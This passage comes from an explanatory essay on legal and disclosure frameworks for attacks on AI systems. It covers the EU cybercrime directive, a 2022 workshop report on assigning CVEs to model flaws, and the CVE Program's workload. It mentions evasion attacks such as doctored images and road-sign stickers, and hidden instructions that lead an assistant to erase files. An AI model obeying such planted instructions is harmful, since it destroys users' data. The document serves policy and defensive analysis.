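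The European Union's directive on attacks against information systems, adopted in 2013, requires member states to punish several offences. Illegal access means intentionally entering a system without right by infringing a security measure, which fits the false face at the login. Illegal system interference means seriously hindering or interrupting a system's functioning, and the directive expressly includes doing so by "inputting computer data", so the attacker needn't have entered the system. That suits evasion better than the American access rules do, but many evasion attacks don't hinder a system seriously enough to qualify. A flood of inputs that makes a filter unusable would, but a single doctored image that the filter wrongly accepts hardly interrupts it. It is also doubtful whether a sticker is computer data before a camera has photographed it. Another offence, altering or deleting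 data, would fit hidden instructions that make an assistant erase files.

### The 2023 workshop report and what followed

The report by Musser and colleagues came out of a July 2022 workshop held by Stanford's Cyber Policy Center and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Participants came from industry, universities and government, and most thought security staff could handle flaws in AI with their existing procedures. The participants adopted a definition of vulnerability that covers anything allowing someone to violate a security policy, whether the cause is a bug, a design decision or a change in the environment. Identifiers, severity scores and coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher warns a company before going public, seemed broad enough for many AI flaws, and the participants saw no need for a second set of procedures.

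They also described where those procedures fit badly. A flaw in a model comes from how its data and training interact, so developers often can't predict it before training the model. Removing it may require expensive retraining, which can make the model worse at its ordinary tasks. Some companies update their models continually or adapt them separately for many devices, so an attack or a defence that works on one version may fail on another. It is also often unclear what counts as an attack.

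Companies normally ask researchers to keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready. Participants disagreed about whether to disclose flaws when no patch is coming. One thought these flaws called for more secrecy, since publication would only help attackers. Another thought that secrecy is meant to give the company time to produce a patch, and that users should otherwise be told about the flaw so they can protect themselves. The second argument is weaker where users can do nothing, but it seems stronger for the roadworks sticker, because a road authority that knows about it can send someone to check the signs.

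The report advises security researchers to consult people who study bias and robustness, because flaws in AI may be more like algorithmic bias than ordinary software bugs. A hiring model that undervalues some applicants and a sign reader that misreads signs with certain stickers may both have learned from poor data, and neither has a faulty line of code to correct. This supports the reliability side's account of what causes evasion. But the report does not conclude that evasion belongs to reliability, and it warns companies against handing AI flaws to their existing security teams without extra training and resources.

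Several of the recommended extensions are now in place or planned. The report identified only one CVE for a machine-learning model, the leak of scores from Proofpoint's email filter, although Apple's Face ID entry is arguably another. The CWE list now has a category for weaknesses specific to AI, and Cisco describes a working group that helps write such entries. OpenAI assigns its own CVE identifiers. The report also called for a trusted forum for companies to share news of attacks, and Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* mentions plans for one, the AI-ISAC. In April 2026 an official of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that funds the CVE Program, said that AI companies should be better represented in the program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

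The people who would have to process reports of evasion are short of time. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) describes a July 2026 forum where participants reported that their workload had risen sharply and that they spent more effort separating usable reports from noise. They also discussed the growing volume of reports that AI brings. Assigning a CVE to every model that someone can fool would add to that load without giving most users a fix to install.
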